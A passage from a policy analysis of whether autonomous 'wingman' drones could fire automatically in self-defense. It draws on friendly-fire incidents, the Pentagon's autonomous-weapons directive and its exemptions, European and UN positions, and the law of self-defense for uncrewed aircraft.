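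Similar mistakes have happened with aircraft. On March 2, 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command initially blamed Kuwaiti air defenses without specifying a weapon. The next day, Rogoway relayed a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwait's airspace. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the losses as friendly fire without identifying who fired.

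If those reports are right, a pilot who could have looked at the targets shot down three of them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot said that pilots normally check for a friendly code and, if there is none, identify the aircraft by eye. The former pilot added that an aircraft that is just flying has shown no hostile intent, even without a code. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before the shootdown, and fear of another attack may have affected the judgment of the pilot who fired.

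Another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, according to the military's preliminary assessment. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats and that the pilot survived. Iran's armed forces said that another F-16 had fired. The US is still investigating, so it is too early to attribute the mistake to a person or a machine. The Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

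These cases weaken the assumption that a wingman would be safe if a person approved every shot, but they don't show that a machine would do better. Much of the information that misled Gettysburg's captain came from equipment, and a fully automatic system would have had to use it too.

### The missiles these defenses stopped

On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. The ship's longer-range defenses had failed to stop it, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy destroyer USS Gravely had to use Phalanx CIWS*. Altman's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reported that no US warship had needed the gun earlier in the campaign. Central Command reported no injuries or damage (quoted in EurAsian Times' *US Navy’s 4,000 Rounds-A-Minute Phalanx Gun Shoots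 Down Houthi Missile*). Automatic fire is easiest to justify in a case like this, when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship full of people.

Successes and failures can also happen on the same night. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that before Gettysburg fired at the Super Hornets, its strike group was under attack, and it shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. By then, Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times. Those attempts explain why crews were ready to fire, but counting them doesn't give a success rate for any particular system or its automatic modes.

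Patriot's record in 2003 is more complete. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, an Arms Control Today article, cites a Central Command spokesperson who said the batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because they were expected to land harmlessly. A ballistic missile's landing point can be predicted from its path, whereas a missile chasing an aircraft can keep changing course.

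Patriot's record looks excellent or alarming depending on whether its mistakes are compared with all coalition flights or only with its targets. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 flights. But when the two aircraft are counted together with the nine ballistic missiles, 2 of 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly. As with missile warnings, mistakes made up a large share of the total despite a very low error rate, because real threats were so rare.

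A wingman would face the same problem. Suppose its software mistakes one in 10,000 passing friendly aircraft for a missile. If it meets 20 friendly aircraft per flight and is attacked by a missile once every 100 flights, then over 500 flights it will fire, on average, at five real missiles and one friendly aircraft. These numbers are invented, but software with that error rate would probably get through a test of 1,000 friendly passes without a mistake, so passing such a test would not be reassuring enough.

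### What a wingman lacks

Ships and batteries made these mistakes despite several conditions that should have made automatic fire safer. A wingman would have few of them.

| Condition | Ship with Phalanx | Patriot battery | Wingman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Moves slowly | Stays in place while operating | Covers 15 kilometers a minute at 250 meters per second |
| Friendly aircraft | Can usually stay out of the gun's short range | Can fly around the battery if planners arrange it | Fly beside the wingman as part of the mission |
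| People watching | A crew aboard | A crew in the control station | A pilot in another aircraft, with other work to do |
| Period of automatic fire | The crew can limit it to an expected attack | The crew can change the mode as the threat changes | May have to last for a whole flight through defended airspace |

A battery's fixed position matters most because it lets people prevent accidents before the software has to identify anything. Planners can draw a zone around the battery and tell pilots to avoid it, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. A zone around a wingman would move with it and would usually include its leader. Letting the leader into the zone would require reliable position reports, and the Gettysburg case shows how dangerous it can be when the links that carry such reports fail.

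An air force could still adopt some of the remedies from these accidents. It could limit the software to the missiles an enemy is known to have, as the British board wanted for Patriot, although this would make the wingman more vulnerable to unexpected ones. It could also test identification between aircraft after takeoff and warn pilots whenever the equipment fails, both of which the RAF commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended for the Tornado.

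If a wingman is protecting only itself, its commanders can also set it to hold fire whenever the identification is doubtful, and accept that they will sometimes lose the aircraft. The Patriot crew lacked that option because they believed a missile was about to hit their own position, and they could have died waiting to be sure.

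## Do existing rules allow a wingman to fire in its own defense?

US policy allows a wingman to fire in its own defense under certain conditions. If a person can stop the wingman, the Pentagon could field one that shoots down incoming missiles on its own, without the senior review that autonomous weapons normally need. The rule for defending uncrewed aircraft is looser than the rule for defending crewed ones. Read literally, it might even allow the wingman to fire at the aircraft that launched the missile.

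The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update by early September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one, so the 2023 text still applies.

### What the Pentagon exempts from senior review

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies, but it doesn't ban any kind of weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, along with the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

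The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* directive (2012) exempted some automatic defenses that a person supervised and that didn't select people as targets. They had to be for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which presumably means attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. They also had to be for defending a base with people in it or for "onboard defense of manned platforms", meaning crewed aircraft, ships or vehicles.

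A Phalanx gun on a destroyer met those conditions, but a wingman defending itself did not, because nobody is aboard. A wingman defending its leader also failed to meet them, because the weapon would be on a different aircraft from the pilot. Both wingman uses would have needed senior review.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts "networked" as well as onboard defense of crewed platforms, so one aircraft can carry the weapon that protects another. It also adds a separate exemption for operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets (equipment, not people) to defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

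Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the old text kept people in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the new text, he writes, the military could put a supervised defense such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle without special approval.

### The words missing from the uncrewed exemption

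The two exemptions in the 2023 text have different conditions.

| Condition | Defending a crewed aircraft | Defending an uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| A person can stop the weapon | Required | Required |
| The target is equipment | Required | Required |
| The defense is "local" | Required | Not mentioned |
| The purpose is to "intercept" an attack | Required | Not mentioned |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Required | Not mentioned |
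| The aircraft is "operationally deployed" | Not mentioned | Required |

Scharre noticed the omission and called it interesting, but didn't explain it. It was probably deliberate, since the directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review also mentions time-critical and saturation attacks only for crewed platforms.

The omission widens the exemption, so a wingman's automatic defense could qualify even against a slow attack that left a person plenty of time to decide. The drafters may have had uncrewed ships in mind, which an enemy could threaten slowly, for example by trying to tow one away. The missing word "intercept" could matter more for aircraft. Intercepting an attack means stopping something on its way, such as a missile, while "defending" a vehicle might also include firing at whatever launched the missile.

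Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, raised this objection in comments to Breaking Defense soon after the new text appeared. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he said, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it didn't target people, even though tanks usually have people inside.

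There is also a case for a narrower reading. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the 2023 changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Letting drones attack tanks without senior review would not be a minor change. But his description shows only what the Pentagon thought it was doing, and later officials will have to apply the policy's wording.

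The uncrewed exemption also fits poorly with the argument from precedent, which relies on short warning times and harmless responses. The crewed exemption is based on urgency, and the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is based on the mildness of the response. The uncrewed exemption requires neither urgency nor a mild response, so the precedent of flares on crewed fighters can't explain why the Pentagon adopted it.

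### What an exempt weapon must still do

An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs approval through the Department of Defense's ordinary buying process, and the other requirements in the department's 2023 directive still apply. Its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers must review it, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may use force.

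The directive also requires the weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Commanders might, for example, allow a wingman to make automatic interceptions only inside a certain block of airspace for the next 40 minutes. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons with no limits on time and geography.

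Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt from review, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check. Under the old policy, the acquisition process didn't require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review.

However, an exempt wingman would skip a check that matters a great deal for automatic interceptors. Before formal development, the senior reviewers must verify that the weapon's target selection and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The Tornado and the Navy jet that Patriot shot down in 2003 were non-targets. The directive lists this check only under the senior review. For an exempt weapon, ordinary testing would have to find such problems, under a general duty to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

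The ordinary rules give less protection if the Pentagon doesn't follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that weapons and other projects with AI didn't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. That finding concerns AI projects in general and doesn't show that any wingman program broke a rule.

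The senior review may not have been much of a barrier anyway. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023, the Pentagon wouldn't comment on individual weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request the waiver together, but now any one of four can. The 2012 text also said the waiver couldn't cover the legal review. The current waiver clause doesn't mention the legal review, but a separate part of the directive still requires one. In a war, the Pentagon could therefore quickly field even a wingman that met none of the exemptions.

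### Do flares and jammers count as weapons?

Flares probably fall outside the directive. Its 2023 text excludes unguided munitions and, in a new line, systems that are not weapon systems. A flare has no guidance and isn't aimed at anything, so it arguably fits both exclusions. US joint doctrine complicates this reading because it has classed flares, jammers and towed decoys together as defensive electronic attack. Even if flares count as weapons, they should qualify for the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

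Whether or not the directive covers automatic flares, they don't create an exception for interceptors. If it doesn't cover them, the Pentagon never had to decide under this policy whether a machine could release them without human approval. If it does, they are exempt because they are non-lethal and non-kinetic. A program manager who wanted to arm a wingman would have to rely on the exemptions for automatic defenses like Phalanx or for defending uncrewed vehicles.

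Jamming is different because the Pentagon has treated it as a use of force. Its 2012 glossary called electronic attack "a form of fires", and the policy at the time exempted "some forms" of it against equipment from senior review. The 2023 policy drops the definition and no longer gives electronic attack as an example, but it keeps the exemption. The exemption doesn't require supervision or an urgent attack. A wingman could therefore jam a radar without anyone able to intervene and still avoid senior review.

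The exemption doesn't extend to destroying the radar. The 2012 definition of electronic attack included anti-radiation weapons, but calling a missile strike "electronic attack" wouldn't exempt it, because a missile with a warhead is lethal and kinetic.

### What happened to the rule on lost communications

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to be designed so that, if the aircraft lost contact with its operator, the weapons could engage only targets that an authorized person had already selected. The 2023 text doesn't contain this rule, and Scharre's commentary doesn't discuss its removal.

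The change may make little difference for semi-autonomous weapons, because one that started choosing its own targets when the link failed would count as autonomous and would need senior review or another exemption. The old rule didn't cover autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't have applied to a wingman approved to fire on its own.

The uncrewed exemption instead requires the wingman to be operator-supervised. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 definition, the design must let operators end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The same glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. These definitions suggest that a wingman doesn't qualify as supervised if it keeps firing after jamming cuts it off from its operators.

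Breaking Defense, by contrast, reported that a networked defensive weapon may still fire if the network goes down and nobody is on site. The directive doesn't expressly permit this; Breaking Defense inferred it from the decision to let the supervisor and the weapon be in different places. The definition of supervision concerns how the weapon is designed, so a wingman could arguably stay exempt during a brief loss of contact. The stricter interpretation, that it would lose the exemption, is more convincing because supervision is a condition of the exemption and an enemy can be expected to jam the link.

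An air force could satisfy the stricter interpretation by making the wingman stop firing interceptors when it loses contact and rely on maneuver, flares and jamming instead. The wingman would then lose its strongest defense when it might need it most. Even with a working link, a pilot may be too busy to supervise the wingman properly.

### Four cases

The table applies both versions of the directive to four things a wingman might do. In each case, the software selects the target and nobody approves the particular action.

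| What the wingman does | Senior review under the 2012 text | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Jams a missile's radar | Not needed | Not needed |
| Intercepts a missile aimed at itself | Needed | Not needed if a person can stop it |
| Intercepts a missile aimed at its crewed leader | Needed | Not needed if a person can stop it, the defense is local, and the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack |
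| Shoots the crewed aircraft that fired | Needed | Unclear |

Jamming is the easiest case. A missile's radar is equipment, and jamming it causes no physical damage.

In the second case, the 2023 text clearly changes the answer. A missile is equipment, and shooting it down counts as defending the wingman under any reading of "defending." The exemption also doesn't require the weapon to be on the vehicle it protects, so one wingman could defend another.

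When the wingman defends its leader, it has to meet the stricter conditions for crewed aircraft, so the Pentagon's policy oddly gives an automatic weapon more freedom to save a drone than to save a pilot. The directive doesn't define a "time-critical" attack or a "local" defense. A missile that will arrive in 12 seconds is surely time-critical, but one launched a minute's flight away is less clearly so. A wingman flying 5 kilometers ahead of its leader might count as providing local defense at the speed of air combat, though someone thinking of a gun on a ship might disagree.

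The fourth case depends on the meaning of "materiel" and "defending". Scharre lists aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as objects that these supervised weapons may target. A crewed fighter therefore seems to count as a materiel target, even though destroying it may kill the pilot. If shooting it also counts as defending the wingman, the shot is exempt from senior review.

That second condition is much harder to meet, because shooting down the launching aircraft may not stop a missile already in the air. The condition is easier to meet if the missile still needs guidance from that aircraft, or if the aircraft is about to fire again. The exemption for crewed platforms includes the word "intercept", which would rule out most such shots. The exemption for uncrewed platforms omits it, which leaves room for a broad reading, but that omission is a weak basis for letting software attack a crewed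 aircraft without senior review. The directive set up a working group that advises whether a weapon needs review, and a program manager would have good reason to consult it.

Even if the shot were exempt, it would still have to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Whether an uncrewed aircraft can claim self-defense is a separate legal question.

### Could the pilot approve the targets in advance?

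Most of these questions would not arise if a person selected each target, because the wingman would then be semi-autonomous. The pilot could, for example, select three missiles on a display and let the software decide when to fire at each.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's 2023 text defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class of targets. Approving "all incoming missiles" before the fight therefore wouldn't make a weapon semi-autonomous, even if the approval covered only a set area and period, though those restrictions would be a useful limit on an autonomous weapon.

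Some cases fall in between, such as when a pilot approves interceptions of any missile that two particular enemy fighters launch in the next ten minutes. The fighters are a discrete group, but they have not yet launched the missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks. The missiles are a harder case, because the tanks at least existed when the commander selected them.

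A real wingman would probably combine several modes. It might need a pilot's order to attack an enemy aircraft but defend itself automatically. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode, so a wingman with automatic defense would not qualify. Under the flow chart, its makers would next ask whether it was an operator-supervised defense of an uncrewed vehicle. If so, the program could proceed without senior review. Each mode should be checked against the rules separately, because otherwise the exemption for a defensive mode could let an offensive mode skip review too.

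The same problem could arise after the wingman enters service, because a software update could add new kinds of targets. The directive bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions without specific approval. This would stop an unapproved update that added ground targets for an ordinary attack. It might not stop one that added the aircraft that launched the missile, because someone could argue that this was still defense.

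### The overdue update and the defense bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, which puts the deadline at September 3. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", which might lead to more exemptions in the new text. But it also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that requirement strictly to automatic defenses, a wingman that kept firing after losing contact would be hard to justify.

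Two proposals for the update would affect wingmen. Just Security proposes that the Pentagon explain how tightly an operator has to define a target group, which would help settle whether a pilot can approve missiles as targets before they are launched. CSIS proposes that the term "autonomous weapon system" include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. A program on the leader's aircraft that assigned interceptors to several wingmen would then clearly count as one. Neither proposal would add the words missing from the uncrewed exemption.

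The Pentagon's public statements have added to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each engagement, but the directive doesn't require this for the weapons it calls autonomous.

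Congress has considered putting some of the policy into law. The Senate's June 2026 version of the annual defense bill would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase used in the directive. According to NOTUS, the bill didn't specify what this judgment would involve. The bill would also have turned some of the directive's testing rules into law and required the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. It had not yet reached the Senate floor.

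The reporting requirement could be the most useful part for a wingman. Much of what is known about the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns comes from investigations that governments chose to publish. Without the requirement, a drone that fired at a friendly aircraft and missed might attract no public attention.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would write new policy too quickly, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less concerned about the update because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he also saw a chance for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Gallego's second worry applies much more strongly to a wingman that shoots at crewed aircraft than to one that shoots only at missiles.

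### What critics say

Opponents of autonomous weapons object less to automatic missile defense than to the rest of the directive. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the 2023 text an inadequate response to the risks. They want a ban on weapons that target people and weapons that operate without meaningful human control. But they acknowledged that an exception for defense against time-critical or saturation attacks on equipment "may be legitimate".

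Human Rights Watch made that concession about the exemption that contains the limiting words, and its critique doesn't address the separate exemption for uncrewed vehicles. Supporters of armed wingmen can fairly cite the concession to justify intercepting a missile, at least in an urgent attack, but not to justify attacking the aircraft that launched it.

Human Rights Watch also objected to a change in the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 text defined it as a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or things that operators didn't mean to target, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. The organization feared that the new wording would ignore indirect harm. If a wingman intercepted the right missile and the debris fell on a village, the engagement might not count as unintended, because nobody used force against the village.

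A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new wording still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which should cover serious harm from debris. Both points weaken the critics' worry, but a test against a target missile over an empty range wouldn't reveal the kind of accident they describe.

Mary Wareham, then of Human Rights Watch, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint", and Horowitz likewise said that it doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Critics and officials still disagree about whether review, testing and existing law are enough without a ban. The disagreement is small for a wingman that only intercepts missiles, because few people want to ban such a defense outright.

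### What France, Britain, Germany and the UN draft would allow

European policies mostly set general principles and have no equivalent of the Pentagon's detailed exemptions. In April 2021, France's Defense Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, as long as commanders set the limits and the machine can't change its own rules on the use of force.

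A French wingman that intercepted missiles under fixed rules would probably pass the committee's test, but one whose software revised those rules in flight would fail. The test depends on who sets the rules, so it doesn't need a special exception for self-defense. It applies to lethal weapons, so it may not cover an interceptor that destroys only missiles.

Britain has addressed automatic defense more directly. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The policy gives the example of a Royal Navy ship whose defenses might have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

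The ship has a crew to save, so the example supports automatic defense of a crewed aircraft better than a wingman's defense of itself. But the wider principle lets people exercise control by setting limits in advance, so it could cover both. JSP 936, the British defense ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, governs how the ministry develops and uses AI in general, so a British wingman would have to satisfy it whether its weapons were for attack or defense.

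German governments have rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control. In 2022 Germany, France and several other European countries proposed at the UN that states outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. Under this proposal, a wingman that followed its commanders' limits and intercepted only missiles would most likely be regulated.

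In 2019 Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a panel of outside experts on the responsible use of new technology in FCAS. Its broad aim was to build human responsibility into the design from the start. The panel's advice has no legal force, but it could still inform a German wingman even though the joint fighter is no longer going ahead.

Government experts at the UN have been negotiating a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons. The version under discussion in 2025 described them much as the Pentagon does, as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. An automatic interceptor could meet that description even though its target is a missile. If it did, the draft would have states limit its targets, the area it covers and how long it operates.

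The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended similar limits in 2021. It would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, and it would ban those designed to target people. An incoming missile is clearly military by nature, but so is a crewed fighter, so that limit alone wouldn't stop a wingman from shooting at one.

More than 70 countries supported a binding treaty when Human Rights Watch reviewed the directive in 2023. The United States opposed negotiating one and had instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. That year, the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the talks had made only modest progress, partly because governments still disagreed about how to define a lethal autonomous weapon.

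## Can an aircraft with no one aboard claim self-defense?

An aircraft can't claim self-defense, but the state that owns it and the commander who sends it may be able to do so on its behalf. Their case is strong when a wingman shoots down a missile, because no one is aboard the missile, but weak when the wingman fires at a crewed aircraft to save only itself. The United States claims a broader right to respond to attacks on its equipment than most countries accept.

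### Three rights with one name

States have a right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter "if an armed attack occurs", as an exception to the Charter's ban on using force against each other. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unofficial guide by British, Canadian, Australian and American military experts, says that governments decide at the highest level whether to invoke this right.

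Unit self-defense lets a commander protect a ship, a squadron or another unit without first asking the government. *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* (Trumbull, 2012) describes it as a right that militaries around the world recognize. US rules also make it an obligation.

Individuals also have a right to protect life. Most moral views and most criminal law allow a person to use force, and to kill if necessary, to stop an attacker who is about to kill them or someone else.

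When a missile approaches a crewed fighter, the personal, unit and state rights of self-defense usually all support shooting it down. If nobody is aboard and nobody else is in danger, the personal right no longer applies. The unit's and the state's rights remain, but lawyers disagree about how far either extends when no life is at stake.

### Hostile acts, hostile intent and the limits on force

The US standing rules of engagement set out when American forces abroad may use force. They date from 2005, and *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army legal guide, still cited them. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly blacked-out copy. The table compares the rules' main terms with those in the Sanremo handbook.

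| Term | US standing rules | Cole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | An attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or designated people or property; also force that directly hinders the forces' mission | An attack |
| Hostile intent | The threat of imminent force of that kind | The threat of an imminent attack |
| Necessity | Exists for as long as the hostile act or hostile intent continues | Exists only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough |
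| Proportionality | The force may exceed that of the attack, but not what a decisive response requires | The nature, duration and scope of the force must not exceed what is required |

The two definitions of necessity could lead to different results for a wingman. If a turn and some flares would defeat the missile, the handbook's definition seems to rule out firing a weapon at the aircraft that launched it. The American definition has no such limit, although the rules call for a warning when time permits.

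The Pentagon's Law of War Manual is closer to the handbook. It allows a state to use force in self-defense only if "no reasonable alternative means of redress are available", and only as far as needed to repel the attack and restore the state's security. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, quotes the manual on this point in Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder on Aborted U.S. Strike and Cyber Operation Against Iran*.

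A missile flying toward a wingman is a hostile act, so nobody has to guess what the enemy intends. Hostile intent is much harder to judge. Cole and colleagues list possible signs of it, such as aiming a weapon, illuminating a target with radar or closing to within firing range, but treat none of them as conclusive. The US rules add that "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Deciding whether a wingman may fire before the enemy does means deciding where defense becomes attack.

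Broad readings of hostile intent have led to deaths. Gaston (2017), in a study of the concept, quotes an investigator who called American troops' use of it "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Most European countries base self-defense on their domestic law and read it more narrowly, but a British soldier told Gaston that an extremely narrow view meant a much higher risk of soldiers coming home dead. An air force that applied a narrow rule to a wingman defending only itself would risk losing aircraft rather than people, so it could set a stricter rule for the wingman than for its pilots.

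The US rules also give weight to whether the target has a crew. Before firing at something in the air, forces should consider whether it is an aircraft or an uncrewed vehicle, whether it is in distress, whether its crew is lost, and whether it might be carrying a defector. None of these concerns applies to a target correctly identified as a missile.

### Why the question matters mostly outside war

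In an armed conflict between states, each side may attack the other's combatants and military equipment even when those targets aren't attacking. Under the US standing rules of engagement, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American troops can attack it without waiting for a hostile act. A wingman's commander could therefore justify shooting down an enemy missile, or the fighter that fired it, without claiming self-defense. The laws of war would still require precautions and forbid excessive harm to civilians.

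Self-defense can still matter in wartime because of a government's own orders, even though the laws of war permit more than self-defense. A government might let a wingman's software fire on its own only in self-defense and require a pilot's approval for everything else. It would then have to define self-defense for the wingman.

Cole and colleagues give three grounds for using force outside armed conflict: self-defense, law enforcement, and a mission that a government or a body such as the UN Security Council has specifically authorized. Suppose a fighter and its wingman fly out over international waters to identify a foreign military aircraft. The two countries are at peace, and nobody has declared the foreign aircraft hostile. If it fires at the wingman, self-defense is probably the only ground for firing back.

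The first missile fired at an uncrewed aircraft may change which law applies. Schmitt argues that Iran began an international armed conflict when it shot down an American drone in 2019, so the laws of war governed whatever followed. But those laws regulate how states fight, so the United States would still have needed a legal basis under the UN Charter for using force at all.

### If only equipment is at risk

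The main objection to self-defense for an uncrewed aircraft is moral. Killing an attacker is justified by the life it saves, and an uncrewed wingman has no life to lose, so nobody may kill to save it. Most people would agree that a guard may not shoot someone to protect an empty truck.

This is a good objection to killing, but it doesn't rule out all force. Shooting down a missile destroys one machine to save another, as if the guard had knocked down a drone about to hit the truck. No one has to show that a life was at stake to justify that.

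The objection applies again if the software makes mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a wingman's software fired at five real missiles and one friendly aircraft over 500 flights. The five correct shots might save five crews if the software were protecting crewed fighters, but they would save only empty aircraft if the wingman were protecting itself. The sixth shot would put a friendly crew in danger. An error rate that an air force might barely accept for protecting pilots could be unjustifiable for protecting equipment, even if the rules let the wingman fire only at missiles.

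One of three replies to the objection is that states may defend their property. For example, the US standing rules address the recovery of wreckage and other government property at sea. A foreign force commits a hostile act if it uses force to disrupt the American recovery of assets vital to national security or other specified property. US forces may then respond with proportionate measures, even though the dispute is over equipment.

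Cole and colleagues are more cautious, treating the defense of property as self-defense only when damage to the property or its destruction is likely to endanger people. Otherwise, separate rules apply, and a government can choose whether they forbid force, allow non-deadly force or allow deadly force. They also assume that commanders have no authority beyond self-defense unless their orders grant it. Under this approach, a wingman that protects only itself is defending property, so its commander needs explicit permission for it to fire.

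American rules oblige commanders to defend their units. If every uncrewed aircraft counted as part of its unit, this duty would extend even to a decoy that the air force had bought to be shot at. That makes little sense, which suggests that the duty mainly concerns people and the mission, although the released text of the rules doesn't settle the point.

Another reply is that the wingman may be protecting a crew. If it intercepts a missile heading for the crewed lead aircraft, it is defending the pilot's life, and it hardly matters that the wingman itself has nobody aboard. The US rules extend unit self-defense to other American forces nearby, but only the president or the defense secretary can authorize the defense of foreign forces, including an ally's pilot.

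The remaining argument for self-defense is that losing the wingman may expose others. A wingman might be jamming a missile battery while its leader escapes, and destroying the wingman would leave the leader's pilot unprotected within seconds. The Sanremo rules on property cover this case, but they require an "imminent threat to life" for deadly force, so the prospect of the squadron having one fewer aircraft the next day isn't enough.

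The table applies these replies to two targets, assuming peacetime and an attack that has already begun.

| Reason for defending the wingman | Firing at the missile | Firing at the crewed aircraft that launched it |
|---|---|---|
| It is state property | Good, if the risk to bystanders is small | Weak in most countries; stronger under the US view |
| It is protecting a crew | Strong | Strong only while that aircraft still threatens the crew |
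| Its loss would soon endanger others | Strong | Depends on how soon and how certain the danger is |

All the reasons for self-defense support shooting down an incoming missile. The case for shooting at the crewed aircraft that launched it is convincing only if people are in danger and the shot would help stop the attack. Shooting at the aircraft may not help once the missile is in the air.

### Iran shoots down a Global Hawk, June 2019

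On June 20, 2019, an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The White House said the drone was at least 20 miles from Iran, while Iran published coordinates that placed it eight miles off the Iranian coast, inside the country's 12-mile territorial limit, according to ZNetwork's *Iran Had the Legal Right to Shoot Down US Spy Drone*, an opinion piece critical of the US position.

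Iran claimed self-defense against the drone in a letter to the UN, invoking Article 51 and saying the aircraft had been spying and had ignored repeated radio warnings. *Iran's Shifting Views on Self-Defense and 'Intraterritorial' Force* (Ingber and Haque, Just Security, 2019) examines the letter. In it, Iran never called the flight an armed attack, even though it had argued in an earlier case at the International Court of Justice that only an armed attack, a narrower category than the use of force, triggers the right to self-defense. Another Just Security commentary argues that surveillance alone should not count as a hostile act.

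Iran may not have needed to invoke Article 51. Ingber and Haque find general agreement that a state may shoot down an unarmed, uncrewed drone inside its borders, at least after a warning if one is feasible, but no agreement on why the law allows it.

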